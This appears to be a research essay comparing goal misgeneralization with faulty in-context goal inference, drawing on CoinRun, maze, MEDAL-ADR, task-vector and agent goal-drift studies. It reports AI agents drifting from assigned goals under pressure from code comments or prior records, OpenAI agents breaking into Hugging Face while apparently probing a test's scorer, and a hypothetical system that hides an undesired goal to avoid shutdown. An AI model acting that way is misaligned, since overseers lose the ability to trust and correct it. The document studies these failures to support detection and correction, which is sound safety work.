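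But they call this only a possible example because the feedback may have been wrong. During training, OpenAI told the raters who compared the model's answers to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness, so the raters might have preferred the advice on stealing. In that case, the model learned what its training rewarded, and the fault was misspecification. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the raters had disagreed about such answers, which would have made the reward noisy. A single reply also can't show that the disposition was fixed. To show that, researchers would have to vary the rest of the prompt and find that the model still answered harmful questions.

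### How a model represents the task

Researchers have looked inside language models for the task that a model infers from its examples. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, found that a single vector, or list of numbers, can hold much of it. Take the prompt "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", which a capable model continues with "Yellow". Hendel and colleagues proposed that the model does this in two steps:

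v = f(S), output = r(x, v).

Here S is the set of examples and x is the new item, "Corn". The function f condenses the examples into a "task vector" v, and r applies that vector to the new item. The function f corresponds to a goal-inference procedure, except that it yields a task, such as "name the colour", rather than a goal.

A transformer processes text in a series of layers, each of which updates a vector for every token. To isolate v, the researchers gave a model the examples followed by a dummy item, "Plum", and copied the vector at the final arrow from a middle layer. They then gave the model a new item with no examples and put the copied vector in the same place. Across seven open models and 18 tasks, such as translating a word or naming a country's capital, the models kept about 80–90% of the accuracy they had with the examples. With neither the examples nor the vector, they managed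 only 10–20%.

In another test, the researchers left the examples of one task in the prompt but inserted the vector for a different task.

| Task in the examples | Task of the inserted vector | Accuracy on the examples' task with nothing inserted | Accuracy on the inserted task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the next letter | Change to upper case | 92% | 77% |
| Give the last item in a list | Give the first item | 95% | 78% |
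| Present to past tense | Present tense to "-ing" form | 96% | 95% |

The models mostly did the inserted task, even though the prompt still contained examples of the other one. In these simple cases, changing one vector was enough to redirect a model without changing its weights or prompt.

In 2024, Todd and colleagues described a related representation, the function vector. It comes from attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. According to *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026), researchers average each head's output at the last token over many prompts that demonstrate the same task, then combine the averages for the few heads that matter most. Adding this vector to the model's internal state on an unrelated prompt makes the model do the task.

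Later work supports the general idea but complicates the details. According to *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025), the two kinds of vector capture similar information and are effective mainly at a few key tokens, such as the colon before an answer. In its experiments, however, function vectors did not transfer tasks in Google's Gemma 3 models. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) compares two methods of choosing the heads. On one task, the methods had only two heads out of ten in common, yet the best vector from each set scored the same. Different sets of heads may therefore be able to carry the same task.

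How a model builds the vector is less clear. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that it is a weighted sum of the examples. If so, a feature that all the examples happen to share, such as a question before every answer, could easily become part of the task the model infers. But Hendel and colleagues studied only tasks with one-token answers, and warn that more complex tasks may need more than one vector. Their results don't show that Gopher represented "ask first" in this way.

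### When the examples are false

Gopher's examples were all correct. *Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023) studied the effect of incorrect examples. The researchers gave language models classification tasks, such as deciding whether a sentence is positive or negative, with up to 40 labelled examples. They kept every label correct in one condition and swapped the labels consistently in another, so that all the positive sentences might be labelled "negative" and all the negative ones "positive".

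With 40 examples, swapping the labels reduced GPT-J's accuracy by 28 percentage points on average across 14 datasets. Random labels reduced it by 15 points, and half correct and half swapped labels reduced it by 12. The model at least partly followed the swapped labels. On tasks with more than two labels, it chose the wrong label that the examples suggested about twice as often as it did without examples.

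A user who gives a model examples with swapped labels might want the labels reversed, and the examples alone can't rule this out, so following them isn't always a mistake. Halawi and colleagues count it as an error because the intended task was ordinary classification. They compare it to completing a programmer's badly written code. The model should infer what the programmer is trying to do, but it may also infer that the programmer wants more bad code.

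The researchers then checked what a model would have answered if it had stopped partway through its layers. In GPT-J, correct and false examples led to similar accuracy in the early layers. On all but two datasets, the accuracies diverged sharply around layers 13 and 14, and false examples reduced accuracy from there on. Removing the influence of the late layers therefore improved the answers.

| Model | Correct labels, full model | Swapped labels, full model | Swapped labels, late layers removed |
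|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 54.2% | 42.0% | 44.6% |
| GPT-J | 65.5% | 37.4% | 47.7% |
| GPT-NeoX | 61.7% | 45.2% | 46.1% |

Removing the late layers changed accuracy with correct labels by less than two percentage points in each of these models. The researchers also found attention heads in the late layers that attend to the labels of similar examples and copy them. Removing five of these heads, about 1% of all attention heads, closed an average of 38.9% of the accuracy gap between correct and false examples.

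In GPT-J, at least, the middle layers thus contained a better answer than the final output. The model may have reached an answer from its general knowledge before it made full use of the examples, so this doesn't mean that it had detected that the examples were false. The improvement was also much smaller in the other two models. Still, the results suggest that a model can process useful evidence and then override it by copying, as may have happened when MEDAL-ADR failed to respond to its penalties.

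### Drifting from an assigned goal

Language models increasingly act as agents, using software tools over many steps. Developers usually give such an agent its goal in a system prompt, a set of standing instructions at the start of the context. As the agent works, its context fills with other material that may suggest different goals. Researchers call an agent's departure from its assigned goal over time "goal drift."

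Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured goal drift in a simulated investment firm. The system prompt told the agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in its portfolio. The agent then received news articles and emails containing arguments for the other goal, but no orders to adopt it. The drift score was the difference between the share of the budget invested in stocks that suited the assigned goal in a run without this pressure and the share in a run with it. For example, a drop from 80% to 60% would give a score of 0.2.

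When the system prompt only stated the goal, four models from 2024 scored between 0.51 and 0.93 with profits as the goal, and between 0.25 and 0.37 with emissions. Drift fell significantly when the prompt added that this was the agent's only goal and that it should ignore the other. Some of the original drift may therefore have been a reasonable response to an unclear instruction. An employee who kept hearing stakeholders complain about emissions might also conclude that profits were no longer the firm's only goal.

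In a harder version, the system prompt told the agent to pursue profits temporarily and then switch to reducing emissions. The longer the agent spent on profits, the more it drifted from the emissions goal afterwards, often by failing to sell the stocks it had bought. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best. It never put new money into the wrong stocks in 240 runs, although it sometimes kept ones it had already bought.

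Arike and colleagues looked for the cause of the drift by changing the record of the first phase. When they replaced it with an equally long message that repeated a single token, most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the original instruction wasn't the main problem. They then restored the users' messages but replaced the agent's replies with random strings. Drift increased with the number of these replies, which suggests that the agents were copying the pattern of their own past behaviour. They call this evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations behind it weren't statistically significant. An agent that copies random strings also can't trade, so this test doesn't show that it had adopted the rival goal.

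Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the pressure test with newer models, using an explicit system prompt. The older GPT-4o mini drifted, but all the newer models stayed on their goal for 30 steps, apart from minor fluctuations. The researchers then gave each model the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted and had it continue for ten more steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had stayed on their goal in the first test, adopted the drift. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.

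A demonstration of bad behaviour thus had an effect that direct pressure didn't. The agents that drifted made a mistake much like the one Ortega and colleagues described, in which an agent treats past actions as evidence about its task. A language model learns mostly from text that others wrote, where earlier text usually helps predict what follows, so it may treat a record of poor decisions as a pattern to continue.

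Some of the failures are harder to classify. In another test, GPT-4o mini's record included a change of goal from emissions to profits. Most of the models that took over recognised the current goal and put new money into profitable stocks, but they didn't sell the old low-emission ones. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the system prompt required the agents to use their whole budget. But an agent that follows the right goal with new money and neglects its existing holdings may be pursuing that goal badly, not pursuing a different one.

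In a clearer test, each model pursued profits for 15 steps, and then the researchers rewrote the system prompt to make emissions the goal, leaving the rest of the context unchanged. The GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch, but a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons at length before acting usually did.

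This failure doesn't seem to come from a fixed proxy goal of making profits. In a separate test, where the system prompt told the models to maximise profits and a user's message told them to minimise emissions, the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently followed the user. Its goal therefore depended on the context, but it gave too much weight to its earlier actions in the first case and to the user's message in the second.

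Prioritizing the system prompt over the user also wasn't enough to prevent drift. Qwen3-235B was among the best models at this, yet it readily continued another model's drift. In a simulated emergency room, however, where the assigned goal was to put insured patients first, most models recovered after taking over from GPT-4o mini, so the effect depends on the setting. Menon and colleagues tested only two settings, with ten runs per experiment in the first and five in the second.

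### Instructions from the wrong source

An agent that reads files or web pages will find text by people with no authority to instruct it. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) tested how such text affects agents that write software. The system prompt included a rule that favoured one value over another, such as speed over security. Comments in the code gave arguments against the rule, and these ranged from a colleague's suggestion to a notice about legal compliance. Three models each worked through 12 programming requests per run, with ten runs per condition.

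One of these models, GPT-5 mini, at first followed a rule that favoured speed over security. When comments argued for security, its rate of violations rose from 0% to 100% by the ninth request. It never broke a rule that favoured useful data over privacy without comments, but broke it in nearly every case with them. It rarely drifted in the opposite direction, from security to speed or from privacy to usefulness. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed a similar asymmetry on two of the three pairs of values. Grok Code Fast 1 differed in that comments led it away from privacy.

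These results combine features of both failures. The comments changed what the agents did, so the agents took part of their goal from a source in the context that had no authority to set it. But the direction of the change depended on the model, which suggests that the weights contained lasting preferences for some values. An agent with such preferences may accept a weak argument from an unreliable source because it supports them.

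Not every violation was clearly an error, either. Some rules told the agents to do things that a careful engineer would question, such as writing passwords into the code. An agent that follows a comment warning against this disobeys its instructions, but it may be doing what its developers would want on reflection. Some violations also occurred without any comments. In a second check, another language model looked for deliberate violations and didn't confirm those under the rule favouring convenience over security, so they may have been capability failures.

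Outside controlled experiments, researchers often can't vary the context and watch what changes. Investigators for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined an incident in which OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they judged that the agents seemed mainly motivated by understanding how the test's scorer worked. This doesn't establish whether training had given the agents a lasting goal of satisfying scorers or they had inferred from this test that satisfying the scorer was their task. If training had rewarded them for exploiting flawed scorers, the reward itself would have been at fault.

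## Which failure is harder to detect

An agent with a misgeneralized goal behaves well in every situation that resembles its training, so more testing in such situations won't expose the fault. Developers need a separating test, a situation where two candidate goals or procedures would lead to different behaviour. Without one, they have to find evidence inside the network or notice something wrong once the agent is in use.

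### What a single failure reveals

A fixed proxy goal becomes apparent when a test makes it and the intended goal require different behavior, as moving the coin did in CoinRun. Once researchers have confirmed a proxy, they can also predict much of what the agent will do elsewhere. If they know that an agent tends to move right, they can expect it to run past a coin on a ledge or leave one that is behind it, without testing each case. The maze agents trained by Brown and Young were similarly predictable, since their choices between some pairs of objects were a good guide to their choices between others.

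A single failure can mislead testers, though, if the agent's goal is less fixed than it looks. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied one of the cheese-seeking mouse networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained. During training, the cheese was always in a five-by-five region in the upper right corner. Mini and colleagues ran the network in about 5,000 mazes where one path led to the cheese and another to the corner. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. A tester who saw it choose the corner once and concluded that the corner was its goal would have been wrong about most of the other mazes.

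Mini and colleagues could predict the network's choices with 82.4% accuracy from three distances: from the cheese to the corner, from the fork to the cheese along the path, and from the fork to the cheese in a straight line. The straight-line distance mattered even after they controlled for path length, so cheese that looks close seems to attract the network even if the walk is long. They conclude that the network pursues different goals in different mazes, but its behavior could also be described as one fixed trade-off between cheese and corner. Under either description, it took thousands of mazes to find a rule that beats a constant guess by 11 percentage points.

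A goal-inference procedure usually needs even more tests, because it can yield a different goal in each context. Some of those tests must include sources that are wrong. The Cultural General Intelligence Team ran 1,000 trials with opposite demonstrations, and MEDAL-ADR always matched the expert's direction. But trials with reliable partners, however many were run, could not show whether it ever checks a partner against its own rewards.

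MEDAL-ADR's failure with an anti-expert also doesn't show what it would do with a partner who gets one sphere in five wrong, or with two partners who disagree. If it simply copies its partner, testers can predict its behaviour in all these cases, just as they can with a simple proxy. But they have to test it with several kinds of partner before they can rule out more complicated procedures.

### How much a clean record is worth

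Suppose an agent passes 300 independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate were 1%, the probability of such a record would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049,

or just under 5%. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no more than about 1%. After n tests without a failure, the corresponding bound p solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives roughly p = 3/n.

By this calculation, the 1,000 trials with MEDAL-ADR imply that it goes round in the wrong direction less than about 0.3% of the time, if the trials were independent. Yet the same agent does far worse than a random policy when its partner is an anti-expert. The bound doesn't rule this out because it holds only for the distribution that the tests came from, which contained no anti-experts.

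Even tests that match real use can miss a fault that depends on several things at once. Suppose an agent fails only when its partner is wrong, its instructions are ambiguous and its rewards arrive late. If each of these happens independently in 1% of cases, all three happen together in one case in a million. The chance that n randomly chosen tests include at least one such case is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ.

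| Number of tests | Chance of including the failure |
|---|---|
| 300 | 0.03% |
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 1 million | 63% |
| 3 million | 95% |

A system that handles a million cases a day would fail in this way about once a day, even though its testers would almost certainly have seen no such failures.

Testers can run far fewer tests if they deliberately create the conditions they suspect matter. If they suspect 20 conditions, testing every set of three would take 20 × 19 × 18 / 6 = 1,140 tests instead of three million. This helps only if the right conditions are among those they suspect. Shah and colleagues describe anticipating all the relevant kinds of variety as a core difficulty, because many features of the world never change during training.

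If a proxy departs from the intended goal in only one situation in a million, random tests will miss it just as often as they miss the faulty procedure above. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to arrange a user's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic. The user always met friends in restaurants, so "book a restaurant" and "arrange the meeting the user would prefer" led to the same bookings. No test based on the user's life up to then would have distinguished the two goals. This proxy is as simple as the one in CoinRun, but its simplicity helps testers only after they have thought of a test that exposes it.

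The number of cases to test grows faster when an agent infers its goal than when its goal is fixed. Five kinds of partner, four kinds of instruction and three patterns of reward make 60 combinations, and testers may want to try each in many worlds. They could ignore most of these combinations if they knew that the agent's goal was fixed. But to find that out, they would have to vary the evidence while holding the task constant, which means trying at least some of the combinations. Until then, they have as much to test as if the agent inferred its goal.

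### Failures in plain view

A faulty procedure is sometimes easier to detect than a fixed proxy. Shah and colleagues exposed the fault in MEDAL-ADR just by replacing the expert with another scripted bot. They didn't need a new world or any knowledge of the network, and the partner was an obvious thing to change because the agent depended on it so heavily. Testing a language model can take even less work. Halawi and colleagues exposed their models' tendency to follow false examples by swapping the labels in a prompt. Finding a fixed proxy, by contrast, requires a guess about which feature of training the agent has learned to pursue, and the agent's successful behaviour may give no clue.

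The failure with the anti-expert was also easy to see as it happened. The spheres environment displays each player's score above its avatar, and the agent's score kept falling as it followed its partner. A simple monitor could have caught this by raising an alarm after three penalties in a row. If an agent with a good partner is penalized at 5% of spheres, as in the earlier illustration, the chance of a false alarm on any three spheres in a row is 0.05³, or one in 8,000. With an anti-expert, the alarm would sound at the fourth sphere, since the first always earns a point.

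A CoinRun agent that runs past the coin misses the 10-point reward but loses no points. Its score stays at zero, just as it would if it hadn't reached the coin yet, so a monitor that watched only the score couldn't detect the failure until the agent ran out of time or died. This contrast comes from the two games' scoring rules, though, not from the kind of failure. If CoinRun deducted points for passing the coin, the score would expose the proxy immediately. Conversely, a faulty procedure could go unnoticed for a long time in a system whose operators have no reliable score to watch.

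These tests all depend on the agent not recognising them as tests. Shah and colleagues describe a hypothetical system that has an undesired goal and knows that people may shut it down if it acts badly. During training, it would behave exactly like a system with the intended goal. A separating test would work only if the system failed to notice the test or believed that its behaviour wouldn't affect its survival. Such a system's goal would be fixed, but it could be much harder to find than MEDAL-ADR's fault, which MEDAL-ADR does nothing to hide.

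Researchers who study deception by AI systems combine tests of behaviour with evidence from inside the model. In their survey *AI Deception*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) list behavioural methods such as cross-examining a model over several turns and checking whether it is consistent across tasks. They also warn that models may learn to evade the tools used to inspect them.

### Evidence from inside the network

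Inspection works best when a person can read the policy directly, as with a decision tree, which is a series of if-then questions that ends in an action. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (Marton, 2026) presents SYMPOL, a method that trains such trees by reinforcement learning. One experiment, which had already appeared in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024), uses a small grid world where the agent must avoid lava and reach a goal square. The goal was always in the top right corner during training, and the lava never moved.

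The trained tree solved this world consistently. But Marton read its rules and found that they amounted to not stepping into lava and keeping an empty square on the agent's left, which makes it follow the wall. The tree had no general way of getting around lava or finding the goal. When Marton moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck, as one would expect from the rules. Neural networks failed in the same way, but nobody could have predicted this from their weights.

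Marton calls this goal misgeneralization. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, it might count as capability misgeneralization instead, because an agent that gets stuck isn't competently pursuing any goal. Either way, reading the policy revealed the fault before any test did.

This advantage depends on the tree being the policy that runs. Other methods first train a neural network and then fit a tree to its behaviour, and Marton found that these trees often performed much worse than the original networks. Someone who reads such a tree may be studying a different policy from the one that training produced. Trees trained directly can also perform worse than neural networks. In a lunar landing task, SYMPOL's trees averaged −57 points, while an ordinary neural network averaged 241.

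In principle, a readable tree could expose a faulty goal-inference procedure as clearly as it could expose a proxy. If the tree included the question "has following this partner cost points?", a reader could check what the agent does when the answer is yes, and if it had no such question, the reader would know that the agent never checks. But each question in Marton's example concerns an object in the agent's current three-by-three view. A tree for the spheres task would also need questions about the past, and it would have to stay small enough to read.

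With ordinary networks, researchers have to search for the parts that matter. About halfway through the mouse network, Mini and colleagues found 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. In 11 of these channels, high values marked the position of the cheese. To test whether these channels influenced the network's choices, the researchers replaced their values with ones recorded in other mazes. Values from mazes with the cheese in a different place changed the most likely action at the fork in 40% of 200 mazes, compared with only 11% when the cheese was in the same place. In some mazes, raising just one of the 32,768 numbers sent the mouse to a spot the researchers had chosen.

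This is good evidence that the network represents the cheese's location and acts on that representation. But it would have been a poor reason to trust the network, because an inspector who found the 11 channels without having watched the mouse might have concluded that it had learned the intended goal, when in many mazes it ignores the cheese and goes to the corner. The search must also have missed other parts of the network that track the cheese, since moving the real cheese redirected the mouse more reliably than editing the channels did.

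The Cultural General Intelligence Team investigated how MEDAL-ADR represented its expert partner. They recorded the state of its 512-neuron memory throughout 200 episodes and trained a simple classifier to predict from that state whether the expert was present. The classifier put over 90% of its weight on a handful of neurons, which the team calls social neurons. Their activity changed sharply in size or sign when the expert left. An agent trained without the attention loss had no such neurons.

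The team also found a "goal neuron" that was active while the agent was inside a sphere, whether or not the sphere earned a point. If the agent entered the same sphere twice, for example, the neuron would fire both times, although only the first visit was rewarded.

Neither discovery reveals the agent's procedure. One agent might copy every partner, while another copies a partner only until its rewards contradict the partner's route. Both would need to detect whether a partner is there and when they have entered a sphere, so both kinds of neuron would probably appear in either agent. The two procedures differ in how a penalty changes the next choice. To see that difference, researchers would have to trace how the network combines its rewards with what it has stored about the route. Task vectors in language models have a similar limit, since they can show which task a model has inferred from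 one prompt but not what it would infer from another.

The goal neuron gives more direct evidence about the procedure. When the agent was alone, a penalty or a repeat visit reduced the neuron's response. With a noisy expert present, penalties no longer had this effect. The team suspects that the neuron represents anticipated reward. If so, the agent may have kept expecting its partner's spheres to be good even after it had lost points on some of them. That kind of misplaced trust would explain its failure with the anti-expert. But this evidence comes from plots of single episodes, with a partner who was erratic rather than consistently wrong. The team also didn't alter the neuron to see whether the agent's choices changed.

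### Asking for help

A monitor can detect a fault during deployment without identifying it if the agent becomes uncertain when something is wrong. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested this idea in CoinRun. They trained one agent on levels with the coin at the far right, then ran it on 1,000 levels where the coin could be anywhere. Whenever the agent seemed uncertain, a second agent, trained on levels like these, chose its action.

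The researchers measured uncertainty in five ways, all based on the probabilities the agent gave to its possible actions. Under one measure, the agent asked for help when even its most probable action had an unusually low probability compared with training. Asking for help improved its performance under all five measures. But the agent asked most often at the far right wall, after it had already made the mistake of passing the coin, and rarely when it came across the coin in the middle of a level.

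Asking at random moments worked significantly better than any of these five methods. Trinh and colleagues suspect this is because random requests were spread over the whole level, so the mentor could steer the agent towards the coin before the agent had passed it. The improvement from asking for help therefore doesn't show that the agent's uncertainty had detected anything.

They also tried a program that detects unusual observations, using either the game image or the agent's internal representation. The version using the internal representation did better than the measures of uncertainty but only about as well as asking at random, and its requests showed no connection with the appearance of a misplaced coin.

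To measure how much the methods could improve, the researchers trained two more programs on the test levels themselves to decide when to call the mentor. Both far outperformed the other methods, though in real use nobody would have the test levels in advance. The program given the game's image called the mentor in 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The program given only the agent's internal representation called in 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent. It had learned to call near ledges, where the coin often was.

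Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin at all, which may be slightly too strong. The coin did have a small effect on the CoinRun agents of Langosco and colleagues, so some information about it must have reached their actions. The second program may not have used a faint trace of the coin because ledges were an easier cue. Even so, a monitor that relies on an agent's learned representations will be weak when those representations leave out too much.

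Penalties do reach MEDAL-ADR's network, and at least one of its neurons responds to them when the agent is alone. The agent's uncertainty might still be a poor warning sign. Almost every moment with an anti-expert looks like training, with a partner ahead and a sphere nearby, so uncertainty may stay low at each step. A program that examined one observation at a time might find nothing unusual either. The episode's history is unusual, though, because a long run of penalties while closely following a partner would have been very rare by the end of training. A monitor for a faulty procedure should therefore look at sequences of events. This is conjecture, as Trinh and colleagues tested only an agent with a fixed proxy.

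For another source of warning, Shah and colleagues suggest training several models that all fit the training data and asking a person when the models disagree. This would help with either failure if the models had learned different goals or procedures. It would have worked for some of Lange and Sprekeler's networks, which disagreed about whether to try the risky option. But if every model has the same bias, they may all run past the coin. Shah and colleagues add that a system that acts only when all its models agree may be too cautious to be useful.

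### When each failure is harder to find

A faulty procedure is harder to find when the fault depends on combinations of evidence, when the testers have only reliable sources to test with, or when the agent draws on sources the testers don't know about. All three are likely for an agent that reads whatever it comes across. A fixed proxy is easier to find in that setting, because one well-chosen test can expose it in almost any context, and the result applies to many other contexts.

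A misgeneralized fixed goal becomes harder to detect than misgeneralized goal inference when the proxy and the intended goal lead to different behavior only in circumstances that nobody has thought to test. The agent can score perfectly for years and show no sign of uncertainty until after it makes a mistake. In that case, a flawed inference procedure that depends on one conspicuous source, such as a partner, is easier to detect, provided that testers can replace the source and reliably measure the result.

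## Which failure is harder to correct

Developers can correct an agent by training it further or by changing what it observes while it runs, which leaves its weights unchanged. Further training works well for correcting a fixed proxy goal once someone has identified the proxy, because developers can add situations in which pursuing the proxy earns less than pursuing the intended goal. Lengthening the episodes in Monster Gridworld did this. Changing what the agent observes does little to correct a fixed goal, but it can redirect an agent that infers its goal from context.

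### Training on the missing cases

Langosco and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that varied training works. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the failure much rarer, and doing so in a larger share of levels reduced it further.

Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and a network with memory. When the coin was always at the end in training, their agent also ran past misplaced coins, and it scored almost the same when they made the coin invisible. Memory therefore didn't stop this agent from learning a fixed proxy.

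They then trained agents with the coin at random positions near the end of the level. An agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level also collected coins in the first 80%, where it had never seen one. This result is an average over ten training runs, with 1,000 test episodes each.

The developers therefore only had to vary the coin's position enough that running to the end worked less well, without covering every position the coin might take. But it is hard to know in advance how much is enough. In the maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, agents kept using location as a proxy until the cheese could appear in quite a large region.

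Both teams trained new agents on the varied levels and didn't retrain agents that had already failed. Their results show how to prevent the failure. Repairing it may be harder, because Brown and Young found that goals from early training can persist through later training. If developers retrained a CoinRun agent that moves right, it might keep some of its tendency to move right wherever the new levels didn't penalise it.

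### Correction without new rewards

Training on new cases usually requires someone to score them. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tried to correct the CoinRun agent without any rewards from the new levels, using a proprietary method called the Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE).

The ACE agent first trained on levels with the coin at the end. It then explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, saving images from the first 50 steps of each. The algorithm compared these with rewarded and unrewarded images from training and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for reaching the coin. A person could then look at an image typical of each candidate and choose the correct one. The agent then trained for 100,000 steps on levels with randomly placed coins, using the chosen function as its reward.

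The researchers tested four agents on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right, with random jumps | 55.50% |
| Ordinary trained agent | 59.13% |
| ACE without a human choice | 65.42% |
| ACE with a human choice | 71.70% |

The first agent ignores the coin, so its score measures how often an agent gets the coin by accident. The ordinary agent scored only 3.6 percentage points higher, perhaps because it was better at avoiding monsters and holes. The ACE agent scored 16.2 points higher with the human choice and 9.9 points higher without it, when it pursued the average of the two candidate rewards.

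The paper's full title claims to solve goal misgeneralization, but even the best agent missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels. Armstrong and colleagues don't report how an agent trained with true rewards on these levels would have scored, so it is unclear how many misses came from a lack of skill. The human choice, though only one bit, also supplied the information that training had left out. Still, the version without that choice did better than the ordinary agent, which suggests that some correction is possible with no human feedback about the new levels.

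The researchers tested ACE only on CoinRun, which has a simple proxy. To correct MEDAL-ADR, a similar method would have to generate the candidates "follow the partner" and "follow the order that earns points". Its unscored experience would also need to include partners who were wrong, because the two candidates lead to the same behaviour when the partner is an expert. A person probably couldn't choose between them from a single image, which would show an agent at a sphere but not how the agent had chosen it.

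### Training against the worst case

Another way to correct a proxy is to have a program search for situations that expose it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* explains why ordinary training may underuse such situations even when it includes some.

Suppose the cheese is in the corner of 99 mazes out of 100, and reaching it earns 1 point. An agent that always goes to the corner averages 0.99 points, while one that always goes to the cheese averages 1. If training stops within 0.01 points of the best possible average, it may produce the agent that goes to the corner. The paper proves more generally that an agent that pursues the proxy can meet the training standard if the share of training levels that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal is no larger than the allowed shortfall.

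The proposed alternative uses regret, which is the difference between what the best possible policy would earn in a level and what the agent earns:

G(π; θ) = max over π′ of V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ),

where θ is the level and V is the expected return. Training then tries to minimise the agent's regret on whichever levels make it largest. In the example, the agent that goes to the corner has a regret of 0 when the cheese is there and 1 when it isn't. A program choosing levels to maximise regret would give it nothing but mazes with the cheese elsewhere, and it could no longer score well by ignoring the cheese.

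If training gets within ε of the smallest possible worst-case regret, the agent will be within ε of optimal on every mix of levels the program could have chosen. This guarantee holds even if nobody knows what the proxy is, provided that the program can produce levels that expose it and the rewards in those levels are correct. In the basic version, the agent must also be able to observe everything about its level.

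The paper tested ordinary and regret-based training in three grid worlds. In the first, the cheese was usually in a corner; in the second, it was usually on a dish; and in the third, the agent collected keys to open chests. The share of levels that distinguished the goals ranged from one in 100,000 to one in ten. Ordinary training needed these levels to make up about 10% of the total in the corner and keys games and about 1% in the dish game, so the 2% that worked in CoinRun isn't a general rule.

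In the corner game, all the regret-based methods worked when 1% of the levels were distinguishing levels, and some worked with fewer. The best method could edit levels to make similar ones, and used a solver to calculate the highest possible return in each. It worked in all three games at every nonzero share tested. With no distinguishing levels at the start, editing could still prevent the failure, but only if the edits could create such levels.

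Developers of more complex systems won't usually have a solver that can compute the best possible return, so the researchers also tried estimating it from the highest return the agent had ever achieved in a level. In the keys game, level editing with this estimate did worse than ordinary training. Chests were scarce in the distinguishing levels, so the agent rarely got a high return there by chance. As a result, the program underestimated how much better the agent could have done and didn't choose those levels often enough.

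### Training with more varied partners

The obvious cases missing from MEDAL-ADR's training are partners who are wrong. The Cultural General Intelligence Team suggests training with many kinds of expert, including some that are noisy and some whose objectives differ from the agent's. It expects an agent trained this way to learn which partners to learn from, what to learn from them and when to explore for itself.

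The team presents this as a hypothesis. It studied how an expert's reliability affects whether an agent learns from partners at all, but not whether the agent learns to reject a partner who is wrong. Shah and colleagues repeat the suggestion, but they tested more varied training on CoinRun instead. Those results are encouraging, but they don't show that the same remedy would work for a learned way of inferring goals.

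Adding a few anti-experts might not be enough. Consider the earlier example with five spheres, in which an agent that copies its partner for ten spheres earns 10 points with an expert and −8 with an anti-expert. If 1% of training partners are anti-experts, the agent's average is

0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−8) = 9.82.

An agent that always knew the right order would average only 10 points, so copying every partner loses less than 2% of the available points. If half of the partners were anti-experts, the copying agent's average would fall to 1 point, and the loss would produce a clear training signal.

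The program that set the difficulty of MEDAL-ADR's training would also need to score the agent differently when its partner is wrong. It made the worlds harder when the agent gained a lot from its partner and easier when it gained little. An agent that rightly ignores an anti-expert gains nothing from it, so its cultural-transmission score with that partner would be about 0. The program would then make the worlds easier, as if the agent had failed to learn.

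The agent also needs a better alternative to following. MEDAL-ADR can't find the correct order of spheres on its own, so training with varied partners might only teach it to stop entering spheres after a penalty. That would avoid large losses without achieving the intended goal. Agents learned to experiment in the simpler version of the task, so training can teach the missing skill, but developers would have to make experimenting worthwhile in harder worlds too.

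If training overcomes these problems and the agent scores well with both experts and anti-experts, it may have learned either to judge partners by their results or to follow a narrower rule that works for these two kinds of partner. Suppose each training partner is right or wrong for the whole episode, and the anti-experts happen to move more slowly than the experts. The agent could then learn any of the following rules.

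| Learned rule | Partners like those in training | A partner who starts right and then goes wrong | A fast anti-expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep checking the partner against rewards | Succeeds | Stops following after some penalties | Stops following after some penalties |
| Check the partner once, at the second sphere | Succeeds | Keeps following | Stops following |
| Follow fast partners only | Succeeds | Depends on the partner's speed | Keeps following |

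The second and third rules are new faults that the old test with an anti-expert might not reveal. The agent would seem repaired, but its procedure would still give the wrong goal for some histories. These faults and the original one are all possible because the training partners don't distinguish between the rules.

To reduce this risk, developers could make sure that speed and other irrelevant features don't predict whether a partner is right, and have some partners change during an episode. They could also reserve some kinds of partner for testing. If the agent handled several unfamiliar kinds well, that would be evidence of sound judgement. If it failed with one, adding that kind to training would fix the known case, but they would then need another unfamiliar kind to test whether the fix generalized.

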